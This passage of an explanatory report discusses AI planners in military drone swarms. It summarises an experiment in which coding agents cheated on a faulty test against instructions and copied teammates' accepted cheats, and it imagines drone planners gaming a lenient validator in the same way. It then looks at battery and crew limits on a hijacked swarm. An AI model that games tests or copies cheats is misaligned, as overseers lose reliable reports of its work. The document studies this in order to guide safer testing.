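Wrong aims might also spread from one planner to another within a group. The best evidence comes from software agents that write code. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass, and instructed the agents not to cheat and to stop and report any task they couldn't complete.

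When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When the team's shared record contained a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% did. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheaters in these networks rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but stayed at 12% when honest agents issued warnings.

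The finding applies to drone groups in which several language models plan and share a log. For example, a planner might count a pickup waiting 400 metres from the bridge as "using the bridge". If a validator that checks only times and map boundaries marks the mission as successful, other planners could copy that interpretation from the log. Little of this applies to most of today's drone groups, because a drone that bids in an auction or runs fixed image software doesn't read its neighbours' work and imitate it.

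An order to stop every vehicle without endangering any civilian may be impossible to carry out. If it is, the planner can't succeed honestly, much like Vaid's agents when they were given the faulty test.

Even then, the numbers wouldn't carry over. All the tasks were programming problems, and most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. The results depend heavily on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The habit also passed only weakly to new agents. When agents took over a new problem with only a predecessor's notes, 39% cheated if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% otherwise.

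The lesson for testing applies to drones better than the measured rates do. A model that behaves well alone may behave differently once it can see that its teammates broke rules without consequence, so engineers should test planners together, with examples of bad behavior in the log. Vaid also recommends accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests. For drones, a person would have to review what the group attacked before any planner could use the mission as an example.

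### Fuel, munitions and launch crews

Battery life still limits what a controller with wrong aims can do. The small aircraft in DARPA's tests at Fort Campbell could fly for 10 to 20 minutes. Someone who hijacked 200 such drones, a third of them armed with one charge each, could carry out at most about 67 attacks before the drones had to land.

Keeping 200 drones operating would take people, and those people could stop working. If each drone needs a new battery every 20 minutes, the group needs 14,400 changes a day. At two minutes per change, 20 people have to be working at all times, and others have to bring the warheads. Sparrow and Henschke point out that even supposedly autonomous weapons rely on humans to load, repair and maintain them.

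The brake works better against a long campaign than a short one. If a coup depends on timing and a few forces, 20 minutes could be enough. The brake is also weaker at sea, where a medium uncrewed vessel might cruise for more than two weeks on one load of fuel, although it can't reload its own weapons.

Crews can stop or slow an attack only if they know that something is wrong. A launch crew that has spent a year following instructions on a screen, as warehouse workers do, may keep following them while the group attacks the wrong side. Armed forces could guard against this by storing warheads away from the drones and having a human officer relay the order to load them over a channel that the group controller can't use.
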